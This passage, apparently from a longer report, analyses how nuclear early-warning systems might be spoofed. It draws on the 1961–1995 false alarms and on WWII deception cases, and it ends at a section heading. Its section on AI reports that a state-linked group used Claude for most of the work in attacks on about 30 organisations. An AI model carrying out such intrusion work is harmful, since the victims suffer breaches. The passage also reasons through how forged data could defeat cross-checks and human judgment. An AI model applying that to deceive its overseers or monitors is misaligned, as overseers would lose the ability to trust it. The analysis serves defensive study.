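According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts realised within minutes on 3 June that the data was wrong. The posts were seeing very different numbers of missiles, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and the sensors had detected nothing.

The first two clues existed only because the errors were random. An intruder could send every post the same numbers and copy the order of a real attack, with satellite detections before radar ones. The 1979 test data probably came close to this, since it was designed to simulate an attack. NORAD's staff took longer to recognise it as false than they did the six-second display of 28 May.

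An intruder who controlled only the messages leaving NORAD could not make the sensors themselves report an attack. In 1980 the satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, so SAC could compare a display of the sensors' own data with a display of NORAD's analysis. But the northern radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD. When SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles and gave those radars as the source, SAC had no direct data from them to check, though it could still check the satellite data, which would have shown that many launches.

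An intruder would therefore have to falsify the direct feeds too, or insert the false data upstream, before the feeds split. A single forgery there would reach both the direct display and NORAD's analysis. The two would match, so the comparison that exposed the accidents would seem to confirm the attack.

Most of the repairs after June 1980 were meant to deal with accidents, and they vary in how well they would work against an intruder. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line checks. From then on, any message with missile numbers set off an alert in NORAD's command post. The alert would expose a forgery sent from inside NORAD's message system, unless the intruder also controlled the alert. It would not expose a forgery that entered on a line outside Cheyenne Mountain.

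Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a short number that the sender calculates from each message and the receiver recalculates. If a fault garbles the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. A 16-bit check misses about one in 65,536 randomly garbled messages. The formula isn't secret, so an intruder can calculate the correct number for a false message, which will then pass every time. A check can detect forgery only if it depends on a secret key.

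Two other changes look more useful against deception. Any sign of attack had previously been enough for SAC's duty officer to alert the bombers, but SAC now told the officer to compare the sensors' data with NORAD's first under most conditions. The command centres also began keeping voice circuits open all the time. By the mid-1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world immediately after any reported launch.

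### Separate lines through one relay

A telephone call is an independent check only if the intruder does not control its path. On 24 November 1961, SAC lost contact with NORAD and the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, at the same moment. SAC had several lines, including commercial telephone circuits, and believed they were independent. Their simultaneous failure looked like the start of an attack, so SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. A B-52 flying near Thule then radioed the base and learned that nothing had happened there. According to a list of nuclear mishaps that Alan Phillips published in 1998, all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

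The relay was a common cause of failure that SAC's planners had missed because they had counted the lines without tracing their routes. An intruder who controlled both the data and telephone circuits at such a relay could not only cut them off but also send false reports and block the call to check them. The radio link to the bomber resolved the 1961 incident because it did not pass through Colorado.

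Even a separate line does not help if the sensor crew's own screens already show the false attack. The March 1980 error at the California radar was roughly of this kind, and people recognised it quickly because they knew a test was under way.

### The case for taking intrusion seriously

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, describe a deliberate version of these alarms. They wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In their scenario, tension with Russia is as high as at any time since the Cold War when NORAD's screens fill with incoming missiles in the middle of the night. The President and his aides know that someone may have faked the warning, but they have no time to find out before they must either launch or risk losing much of the American arsenal. The intruder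 might have tampered with infrared sensors during manufacture, or have sent false alerts through the warning computers. (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call both of these spoofing, although the second is false data injection.)

They say this could "absolutely" happen, citing the 1980 alarm and a Soviet one from 1983. The accidents are good evidence that false data can reach the command posts and cause a serious response, since it looked serious enough to start bomber engines and the people involved needed several minutes or more to deal with it. They are much weaker evidence that an outsider could put data there, because the faulty chip and the test software were both already inside the network.

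Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer rely largely on the Defense Science Board for that. The board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2013 that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-resourced opponent. It knew of no technical approach that would protect the Defense Department comprehensively, and it urged immediate action to ensure that the nuclear deterrent could survive the worst cyberattacks. The board was assessing military computing in general and did not report that anyone had broken into the missile-warning network.

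The government replied in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, acknowledging the threat but calling nuclear command and control "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer answered that this could be true only on the day of the assessment, because the systems and the methods of attack keep changing. They recommended, among other measures, giving leaders more time to decide.

The strongest doubts concern the operation's difficulty. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to these networks and covert control over them "cannot be overstated". Nearly every such operation needs custom engineering and a great deal of intelligence about the target. Intruders usually need a long time inside a network, during which the defenders may notice them. Lindsay thinks the balance starts to favour the defence when the target is complex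 and valuable. To fake an attack, the intruder would also have to get the timing, numbers and paths of many missiles right on the first attempt, because a full rehearsal on the real network would set off an alarm.

An intruder who tested a forged message for only a few seconds might go unnoticed, though. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, and that nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980. Staff dismissed the 28 May display as an anomaly after six seconds, although NORAD did start a technical investigation.

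Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also acknowledge that, as of 2018, nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a government that found an intruder in its warning network would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and an intruder waiting for a crisis would have done nothing visible yet. Still, the lack of disclosed attacks fits Lindsay's view that such operations are difficult, and the publicly known false alarms so far have come from faults and mistakes.

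### Who would want a false attack

A nuclear state has little reason to fake an attack by its own forces. If Russia made American screens show Russian missiles and the deception worked, the United States would retaliate against Russia. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer therefore think, much as Falcone and colleagues do, that a third party or a non-state group would be the most plausible culprit.

Andrew Futter, a political scientist who belonged to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's study group, draws a related distinction in his 2018 book *Hacking the Bomb* between attacks on nuclear systems meant to enable a launch or an explosion and those meant to disable weapons or the means of controlling them. Enabling attacks would mostly appeal to terrorists or other third parties, while disabling attacks would be more useful to rival states.

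The actors who would gain most from a false attack are thus probably the least able to carry one out. A terrorist group is unlikely to be able to do the years of intelligence work that Lindsay describes, and the major powers that could do it would risk their own destruction. A capable state hostile to both sides of a crisis might have the means and the motive, but it would have to accept the fallout and economic collapse of a large nuclear war and the risk that someone would trace the operation to it.

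A third party that faked an attack warning in one country might get some help from that country's reaction. If the country started its bombers or launched its command aircraft, its adversary's sensors and spies would detect real military activity that the deceiver did not have to fake. In November 1979, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The following June, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet warning crews might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

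A false alarm could also have the more limited purpose of making the victim ignore a real attack or respond to it slowly. After June 1980, Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if erroneous data had come first, since they might have spent the crucial minutes looking for the source of the error. A state planning a first strike could therefore have a reason to fake an attack that it wanted the victim to recognise as fake, though it would run a considerable risk that the victim believed it.

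Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer mention in a footnote that a state would be more likely to use a cyberattack to hide a real attack than to invent one. The precedents that Lindsay cites support this, since both were attempts to stop a military system from working rather than to invent an attack. A Cold War programme called Canopy Wing aimed to degrade Soviet command and control, and Israel reportedly used a cyber operation to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility.

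This preference is also practical, because a false attack immediately attracts the attention of everyone in the warning system, and they start looking for inconsistencies. A display that shows no missiles goes unnoticed because it almost always looks that way. An intruder would want to keep sending routine messages like those of 1980, with their rows of zeros, while real missiles were in flight. This false calm would only have to last until the missiles arrived, whereas a false attack must be convincing enough for a president to act on it.

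Even a perfectly hidden attack would not disarm the United States, since submarines at sea could still retaliate. This makes masking an attack less valuable, but a surprise attack might still destroy command posts, bombers on the ground and missiles in their silos.

Warning systems could also cause a crisis even if no one tries to fake or hide an attack. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has argued that a state that finds malicious software in its nuclear command network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to strike. Some American warning satellites support both conventional and nuclear operations, so an enemy might interfere with them to win a conventional battle, and American leaders might mistake this for the start of a nuclear war. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer raise the same problem and doubt that a promise to leave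 such systems alone could be verified. Lindsay also lists the risk that a spy who breaks into the network only to read its messages might damage it by mistake.

### How AI changes the cost of breaking in

If difficulty is the main protection against a third party faking an attack, anything that makes intrusion easier matters a good deal. According to GAO, NORAD's computer system already had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in 1981. No team of people could read all that code closely, and finding an exploitable mistake in so much code used to take scarce experts a long time.

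AI had already lowered this cost considerably by 2025. That August, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. In November, the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made a few key decisions.

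None of these targets was a missile-warning network. The contest entrants had the source code, while the code for warning systems is secret and much of it runs on networks with no direct connection to the internet. An intruder would still have to obtain the software, or a way to examine it from outside, and learn what the command posts expect an attack to look like. Spies, bribed insiders and tampered components remain important for that. AI helps more with the technical work than with getting physical access.

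A mathematical weakness in an authentication method could let an intruder without the secret key forge messages on any link that used the method. Several supposedly separate channels would then share a vulnerability, even if their cables never passed through the same building. Military designers can use different methods on different links, though this makes the system harder to build and maintain.

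Defenders can use the same tools, with the advantage of running them on the complete source code. The contest entrants repaired most of the planted flaws they found. But a warning network cannot install repairs as quickly as an ordinary website, because each change needs testing, and testing put false attacks into the live system in 1979 and March 1980. An older flaw might therefore stay unrepaired for months after AI had made it easy to find.

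## The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995

The best-known Soviet and Russian alarms began with the sensors, unlike the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, which began in computers that passed on warning data. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and in January 1995 a Russian radar detected a real rocket that looked like a missile. Each time only one type of sensor raised the alarm, and people had to decide whether it meant an attack.

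Most of the public evidence about both cases comes from memoirs and interviews. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls documentary evidence about such accidents "virtually nonexistent".

### Sunlight and the Oko satellites

At the end of 1982, the Soviet military accepted for service its Oko ("eye") satellites, which were designed to detect launches from American missile silos. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes their long, narrow orbits, which took them almost 40,000 kilometres from the Earth. For about six hours a day, each satellite could view the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, past the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. Four satellites could keep a continuous watch, and seven were working in September 1983.

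This viewing angle should have prevented false alarms from sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the sensors used infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Sunlight reflected from low clouds would have to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and little of it would arrive. But the air also hid a missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometres.

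Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, a satellite called Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues suggest that clouds above most of the air that would have absorbed the light reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported five launches, one after another. If this is right, all five reports had the same cause, and the later ones did not confirm the first.

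Forden and colleagues inferred this from the orbit and the date, and call it a guess. It is consistent with the Soviet investigators' reported finding that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The finding became public through the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, a Soviet air-defence general. From 1984 the Soviet Union kept another satellite over the Atlantic, which viewed the same missile fields from a different direction and was unlikely to pick up the same reflection.

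### What Petrov knew and what he reported

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a software engineer, was the officer in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south-west of Moscow. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time improving Oko's programs and knew that the system had entered service before it was ready.

In Podvig's reconstruction, the computer first reported a single launch and a few minutes later raised its warning to "missile attack". The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. They could also look at the pictures from the satellite's sensors, which did not show the missiles. Petrov told the command centre above his that he judged the alarm false.

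Podvig thinks the alarm travelled up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed it. Forden and colleagues note that Petrov seems to have described superiors calling him for more information, which supports this account. The Arms Control Association repeats a more dramatic version, in which Petrov defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but he probably advised people who already had the warning.

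Physics Today adds that Petrov trusted ground radar more than the satellites, and that the radar showed nothing unusual. The satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, because a radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon. For roughly the first 15 minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. The Soviet Union had also built radars to detect launches beyond the horizon by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but they never worked well enough to be useful. If Petrov reported within the first ten minutes or so, the radar could only have confirmed his judgment afterwards.

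Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm are known from interviews he gave years later. Other accounts agree that there was a false alarm and that a high-level commission reported on it to the defence minister, though one semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July. Petrov's belief that the investigators wanted to blame him for faults in a rushed system is plausible, but it rests on his word.

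Podvig doubts that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and their leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the communication system to carry a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This condition is much harder to fake than agreement between satellites and radar, because a deceiver would need real nuclear explosions or control of the system that reported them. However, many missiles may be destroyed in their silos during the wait.

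### The rocket that looked like a Trident

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, in north-western Russia, detected it.

Forden and colleagues explain why the rocket resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The first two of its four stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then burned at about the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nose cone at about the right moment. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that this combination set off an automatic alarm.

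The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the American silos would take to Moscow. An American first strike might have begun with a single nuclear explosion at high altitude to blind the Russian radars. Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, illustrates the danger with an American test of 1962, in which a 1.4-megaton weapon exploded 400 kilometres up. For tens of minutes, a radar would be unable to see behind such an explosion.

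Russia's Oko satellites could neither confirm nor rule out the supposed Trident, because they watched American silos and not the sea off Norway. All nine positions in the elliptical orbits were full, and the satellites detected no launches from the silos, so Russian commanders could be fairly confident that no large land-based attack had begun. Forden and colleagues say that the commanders had no reliable way to exclude an attack by other submarines. Podvig's history suggests that Russia did have some coverage, since two experimental satellites launched in 1992 could detect submarine missiles in the Atlantic.

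Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crew. According to a Russian newspaper account, the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather.

### How far the 1995 alarm went

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had "used for the first time my 'black' suitcase", the terminal that connects Russia's leaders in a nuclear emergency. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) says that military leaders kept Yeltsin informed until the rocket had passed its highest point, at about 1,400 kilometres. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm activated the suitcase, but that officials resolved it within minutes and the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews.

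Podvig is sceptical. He found no disinterested and knowledgeable source to confirm that anyone activated the terminals that day, and he found some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he said the alarm had probably got no further than the early-warning army's command centre.

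Yeltsin had a reason to exaggerate. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* pointed out at the time that the war in Chechnya had made the army look weak, and that the rocket let him remind the world of his nuclear weapons. The missile-warning forces also had an interest in seeming useful, because they were resisting a takeover by another service. The detection is well established, and an automatic alarm is very likely. Yeltsin's part in the decision remains doubtful, and there is no account of anyone issuing the preliminary command.

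### Postol's argument about the gaps

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that gaps in Russia's satellite coverage make a mistaken launch more likely. If satellites cannot watch the oceans, radar provides the first warning of a submarine attack. Postol estimates that this leaves seven or eight minutes to respond, while detecting the attack, conferring and launching missiles would take between seven and 13 minutes.

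Postol thinks the problem persisted in 2022. Russia had put all four of its new Tundra satellites into elongated orbits like Oko's, and he took this to mean that they still viewed only the rim of the Earth. The orbits alone do not prove that, because Podvig's history describes Soviet plans for satellites that could look down from the same kind of orbit and detect missiles against the Earth's surface. In a reply that Postol includes in his slides, three Russian specialists said that the new satellites and other improvements would let Russia detect an attack in time.

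Podvig wrote the 2000 article with Postol and Forden, but he drew a milder conclusion in his own *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003). He argues that Soviet planners accepted the gaps because they wanted to detect a massive attack, which would have to include land-based missiles. Officers who know that a system is poor will not rely on it to launch nuclear weapons. This is reassuring only if Russian leaders would still wait for explosions before launching. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for using nuclear weapons, although Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little.

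Gaps in satellite coverage can also make deception easier. In a gap, even a real attack cannot satisfy a rule that requires detection by both satellites and radar. Leaders must then either ignore the radar or accept it alone, and if they accept it alone, a deceiver has to fool only the radar.

### Whether a deceiver could have removed the doubts

Petrov had good reasons to suspect an error. The table lists what someone who knew those reasons in advance could have done about each.

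| Reason for doubt in 1983 | What a deceiver could do |
|---|---|
| Five missiles were too few for a first strike | Fake hundreds, which is easy in a data stream but hard if each missile needs its own false light |
| An attack out of the blue was unlikely | Wait for a crisis |
| The satellite system was new and unreliable | Wait until it had a better record |
| The satellite's pictures did not show the missiles | Forge the pictures as well, or corrupt the data before it reaches both the computer and the screen |
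| Radar detected nothing | Forge matching radar tracks, or aim for a decision before radar could be expected to detect anything |

Petrov had expectations about the number of missiles, the political situation and the system's record. With planning and patience, a deceiver could satisfy them without affecting another sensor. They were also easy to guess. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Petrov's superiors had told him repeatedly that an American strike would be massive.

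The pictures were a better obstacle to spoofing, but they did not come from an independent sensor. They came from the same satellite as the alarm and over the same link to the ground, where computers did nearly all the processing. They could expose a software error, which is what the commission found, but not false data on the link. Only the radar was physically separate, and it could not help for the first 15 minutes.

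A deceiver would have found it harder to plan for Petrov's knowledge of the software's weaknesses. But he was on duty partly by luck, and a deceiver who knew the rota could have chosen a night when he was off duty.

In 1995 the radar correctly reported a real object, so a deceiver could have repeated the episode by launching a similar rocket without notice during a crisis. The absence of launches from American silos would still have been a reason for doubt, but only a partial one, because an explosion meant to blind the radar might come before the main attack. The strongest evidence against an attack was that after roughly ten minutes the rocket was near its highest point and had neither exploded nor turned towards Russia. A deceiver with an unarmed rocket could not have changed that, so the deception would have worked only if somebody had acted sooner.

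### Why Petrov's success is weak evidence

The reflections over Montana registered as five missiles by accident, because of where the clouds were, and were very unlikely to match Petrov's idea of an American attack. Someone planning a fake would start from that idea. Petrov's success is therefore little evidence of how people would cope with a forgery designed to convince them, though it is some evidence of how they detect accidents.

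It is also a single case. If we treat it as one trial with one success, the usual 95 percent confidence level rules out only success rates below 5 percent, even for accidental false alarms. Because every known warning of a nuclear attack has been false, an officer who dismissed all of them would have a perfect record, but would also dismiss a real attack. Podvig reports that Soviet operators widely distrusted their warning systems and read ambiguous signals accordingly, so some of their good judgment may have been habitual disbelief.

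Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles could have helped an attacker. The attack that the 1995 rocket resembled would have begun with one missile, so an officer who reasoned as Petrov did would have dismissed it as a false alarm.

Two other Soviet incidents add a little evidence. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces. All but one recognised it as a mistake. These centres are a better sample than the one officer in 1983, although they may all have noticed the same clue. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program on the live computer to impress a visiting official. It showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. Like the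 American test data of 1979, the simulated attack was closer to a deliberate fake than the sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm.

Petrov's decision shows that a person can act on the absence of evidence that no rule mentions. The computer's conditions for an alarm had been met, and the crew's checks had found nothing wrong. But Petrov expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and he gave weight to their absence. A corroboration rule covers only the evidence its designers included, so a deceiver who knows the rule knows what to forge. To fool a person, the deceiver must also guess what that person will look for. This is easier when the person's expectation comes from training, as Petrov's did, because a spy can find out what the trainers teach.

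## Wartime deceptions that fooled people through several channels at once

The Second World War is a better test of the claim that human judgment resists deception than the accidental alarms of 1979 to 1995. Its deceivers worked against experienced officers who expected the enemy to try to mislead them, and historians have since compared the plans with what the victims believed. In the three cases below, the victims had some true evidence while the deception was working.

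### Jones's Lemma

The physicist R. V. Jones ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff during the war. According to the principle named after him, deceiving someone becomes harder the more channels of information that person has, but, within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe the deception.

In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, Jones advised intelligence services to open as many channels as they can, in the hope that the enemy will fail to block some of them. He also wanted each channel made more sophisticated, so that a false signal would have to match a real one in more respects.

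Jones gives the example of metal strips, which British bombers dropped in clouds to produce false radar echoes. He observed that this worked best when the defenders relied on radar alone. The strips reflect radio waves much as an aircraft does, but they make no engine noise and soon drift at the speed of the wind. Defenders who can also listen for engines, or whose radar measures speed, have a good chance of telling the strips from a bomber.

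Jones's other example is the naval mine that explodes only when it detects several signals together, such as a ship's magnetism, its noise and the change in water pressure as it passes. He remarked that a decoy able to produce all of these would be very nearly a ship. ibiblio's *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of the British official naval history, mentions mines off the English east coast in early 1942 that responded to magnetism and sound in combination. Such a mine applies a corroboration rule, and a minesweeper tries to deceive it by producing the required signals from a safe distance. A navy that has recovered a mine and taken it apart knows exactly which signals to imitate, but it still has to build equipment that can produce them.

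### Two weeks of interference before the Channel Dash

In early 1942 three large German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, were at Brest in western France, and Hitler wanted them back in Germany. The short route ran up the English Channel, within range of British coastal radar. Jamming could hide the ships, but a sudden burst of it on the day they sailed would have alerted the British. Byford's *‘Executive Fuller!’* describes how General Martini, the Luftwaffe's director of communications, instead gradually raised the level of interference over two weeks. According to the official history, the jamming had come and gone for some weeks, while the Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* gives only three days.

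The ships left Brest on the night of 11 February. At about 9:20 the next morning the Germans began to jam the coastal radars, but the British saw no particular significance in it until it became continuous an hour later. Radar had also shown German aircraft circling north of Le Havre since 8:25, but that was also common. Some watch officers found the interference suspicious, and Byford says others branded them "scaremongers".

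The operators' reasoning was understandable. For an operator who did not know what the interference meant and simply counted 14 harmless days, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of trouble on the fifteenth at 1/(14 + 2), or about 6 percent. But the rule assumes that the fifteenth day is like the others. The Germans were choosing which day would be different, so the harmless days were no evidence about the last one. A computer that adjusted its alarm threshold to recent noise would have failed in the same way.

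The Germans did not control everything the British could observe. Three lines of patrol aircraft with their own radar were supposed to watch for the ships at night, but all three missed them. Byford mainly blames breakdowns and bad management, including a blown fuse, a damp spark plug and a station commander who called one aircraft home early because he feared fog. The official history on ibiblio gives a different account of two of the patrols, but it does not attribute the failures to a German trick either. Coastal Command, which flew the patrols, never told the naval commander at Dover how much of the coverage had failed. He and the other commanders took the lack of a sighting to mean that the ships were still in harbour.

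The jamming did not blind every radar. According to the RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022), a new set on the cliffs above Dover gave a solid plot of something moving north-east at 25 knots. The British first identified it as rescue aircraft. Igoe, a controller who came on duty later that morning, realised that 25 knots was too fast for a convoy of freighters and far too slow for an aircraft. He telephoned a warning to his group headquarters and sent up two Spitfires to look. RAF historians think more attacks on the ships would have been possible if headquarters had given his warning the priority it deserved.

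On 2 February the Admiralty predicted that the German ships would probably come up the Channel, with destroyers around them and 20 fighters overhead. It expected them to come in the dark, and the naval commander at Dover thought they would reach the Straits at or before daylight. The Germans cared more about leaving Brest in secret than about passing Dover in the dark, so they left at night and passed Dover around noon. By then the British forces had stood down from their dawn readiness. Two Spitfire pilots flew over the ships at 10:42 but reported them only after landing, and the planned attacks got under way at about 11:30.

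The Germans had also planted a false story. They spread rumours in Brest of a voyage to the South Atlantic, carried tropical helmets on board in plain view, and had French dockers load oil barrels marked for tropical use. The Admiralty still considered an Atlantic sortie improbable. The noise, which was not part of any false story, seems to have helped the Germans more than this one did.

Like Petrov, Igoe used knowledge that no warning rule contained. But the people who first saw the plot explained it away, and the headquarters that received his warning was slow to act on it. Jones offered the simpler explanation that the British failed because keeping a continuous watch is tiring.

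### Flares over Berlin

On the night of 17 August 1943, Britain's Bomber Command sent nearly 600 aircraft to attack Peenemünde, the main German centre for developing long-range rockets, on the Baltic coast. Mosquitoes, small and fast bombers, had made minor raids on Berlin on earlier nights, and eight of them flew there again that night. They dropped flares and target markers of the kind that usually came before a heavy raid, and German controllers sent their night fighters to defend the capital.

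The British controlled what the Germans saw over Berlin. The aircraft and flares were real, as a staged rocket launch would be, but the Germans misinterpreted them. Berlin was an obvious target after the destruction of Hamburg three weeks earlier, and previous raids had presumably encouraged the German controllers to associate aircraft approaching over the Baltic with an attack on the city.

The British could not hide the attack on Peenemünde itself, because their markers and fires were visible from far away. As the attack went on, the Germans worked out what was happening. The Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid* gives the British losses as 40 aircraft, 29 of them from the third and last wave, which attacked after the night fighters had arrived in force. That wave lost about 17 percent of its aircraft, while the rest of the force lost less than 3 percent.

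The delay was probably not the only reason for the difference. German fighters used upward-firing cannon for the first time that night, and two aircraft carrying them are thought to have shot down six bombers. Even if all six came from the last wave, that wave's other losses would still be about 14 percent.

The Germans therefore recognised the deception within a single raid, once they had a channel that the British did not control. They also learned over a longer period. By that autumn they rarely fell for a handful of Mosquitoes dropping flares, so Bomber Command had to fly more elaborate diversions. This is good evidence that people adapt to a trick they have seen before. A missile-warning crew is unlikely to get that practice, because the first successful deception might start a nuclear war.

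### The invasion that never came to Calais

The Allied deception for D-Day, the landing in Normandy on 6 June 1944, had to survive much stronger evidence. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) summarises Fortitude South, the part of the plan meant to convince the Germans that Normandy was a preliminary to a much larger invasion at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allies simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and supported the deception with agents' reports, rumours and bombing.

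The Allies almost wholly controlled several of these channels. The British had caught or recruited Germany's agents in Britain and were writing their reports. Radio operators exchanged the messages that a large army group would have sent, and dummy landing craft were placed where German aircraft might photograph them. The agents' reports, the radio traffic and the dummies agreed because the same planners had arranged them all.

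Simple arithmetic illustrates the second half of Jones's Lemma. Suppose a German analyst starts with even odds that Calais is the real target, then receives an agent's report, an intercepted radio message and a photograph. Each seems four times as likely to appear if Calais is the target as if it isn't. If the three are independent, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if one group of planners produced all three, the same evidence would have appeared wherever the Allies meant to land, and the odds should have stayed even. The analyst would be wrong to assume independence but couldn't discover the mistake from the three reports alone.

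The Allies could not hide the landing itself. From 6 June the Germans were fighting a very large army in Normandy, yet for six weeks they kept powerful forces near Calais to wait for another one. The fighting in Normandy fitted the false story, which had predicted a landing elsewhere first. A deceiver can sometimes leave a true channel open and give the victim a reason to expect what it will show.

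Hitler and most of his generals already thought the main attack would come at Calais, but they were not completely certain and kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues distinguish deceptions that make the victim confident of one wrong answer from those that leave the victim unsure among many. They place Fortitude South, as it stood on the eve of D-Day, about three quarters of the way from the second kind to the first. The wider plan, Bodyguard, also threatened Scandinavia, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans.

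Success also depended on knowing what the Germans believed. The British were reading many of their secret messages and could adjust the false story to suit. The National Research Council's *A Broader Concept of Deception* (1991) describes deception as almost irresistible when one source feeds the victim false information and another reports how the victim has received it. The report adds that the reputation of an officer who runs an informant depends on the informant's honesty. German handlers thus had reasons to defend the agents who were misleading them. The report also cites the sociologist Erving Goffman's warning that the best evidence for detecting a lie is also the best evidence for the liar to tamper with.

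### Why suspicion was not enough

Deception planners call the exploitation of existing beliefs Magruder's principle. Posey and Zesinger (2025) write in *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* that it is far easier to fool opponents into something they already believe. In his psychological contribution to the 1980 study by Daniel and colleagues, Richards Heuer argued that people tend to favour their first hypothesis even after being warned of a possible deception. They also trust consistent information over complete information, and a deceiver who controls several channels can supply plenty of consistent information.

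Before attacking the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany could not hide its build-up along the border, so it passed the build-up off as an exercise linked to the planned invasion of Britain. Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack, and the Germans encouraged that expectation. Soviet intelligence could see the troops, but this helped little while Stalin had another explanation for them.

A later case comes closer to spoofing several sensors. In January 1967, American F-4 fighters over North Vietnam posed as F-105s, which were less agile and flew predictable bombing missions. The F-4 pilots imitated the F-105s' radio chatter and procedures, and carried the same jamming pods so that their electronic signature would match. The North Vietnamese therefore had two kinds of evidence that this was a familiar bombing mission. They sent up their MiG-21s and lost seven, while the Americans lost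 none. The deception only had to last until the MiG pilots were close enough to identify the aircraft by sight.

Fear of deception can also make people doubt something true. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff wondered whether the evidence for the V-1, a German flying bomb, was a hoax to divert effort from the Normandy landings. They agreed to send equipment only if someone of their choosing could examine all the British evidence, and they sent H. P. Robertson, a Princeton mathematician, to London. Jones, who at first resented the inspection, recalled that Robertson was convinced within an hour. Seeing the separate reports, and not only the conclusion, seems to have persuaded him. Missile warning leaves little time for this kind of inspection.

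The radar contact before Pearl Harbor was real, but an officer dismissed it as friendly bombers. He knew that American B-17s were due from California that morning from roughly the same direction, and they were in fact on their way. Only about a dozen were coming, though, and apparently nobody told him that the radar showed more than 50 aircraft.

The number of missiles helped Petrov dismiss a false alarm in 1983. The number of aircraft could likewise have exposed the real attack on Pearl Harbor, but it was left out of a telephone call. A second channel had also produced a warning shortly before the radar contact, when the American destroyer *Ward* reported attacking a submarine at the harbour entrance. The destroyer belonged to the navy and the radar to the army, and nobody matched the two reports before the bombs fell. Deception caused neither the mistaken explanation of the radar contact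 nor the failure to match the reports.

### What 224 cases can and cannot prove

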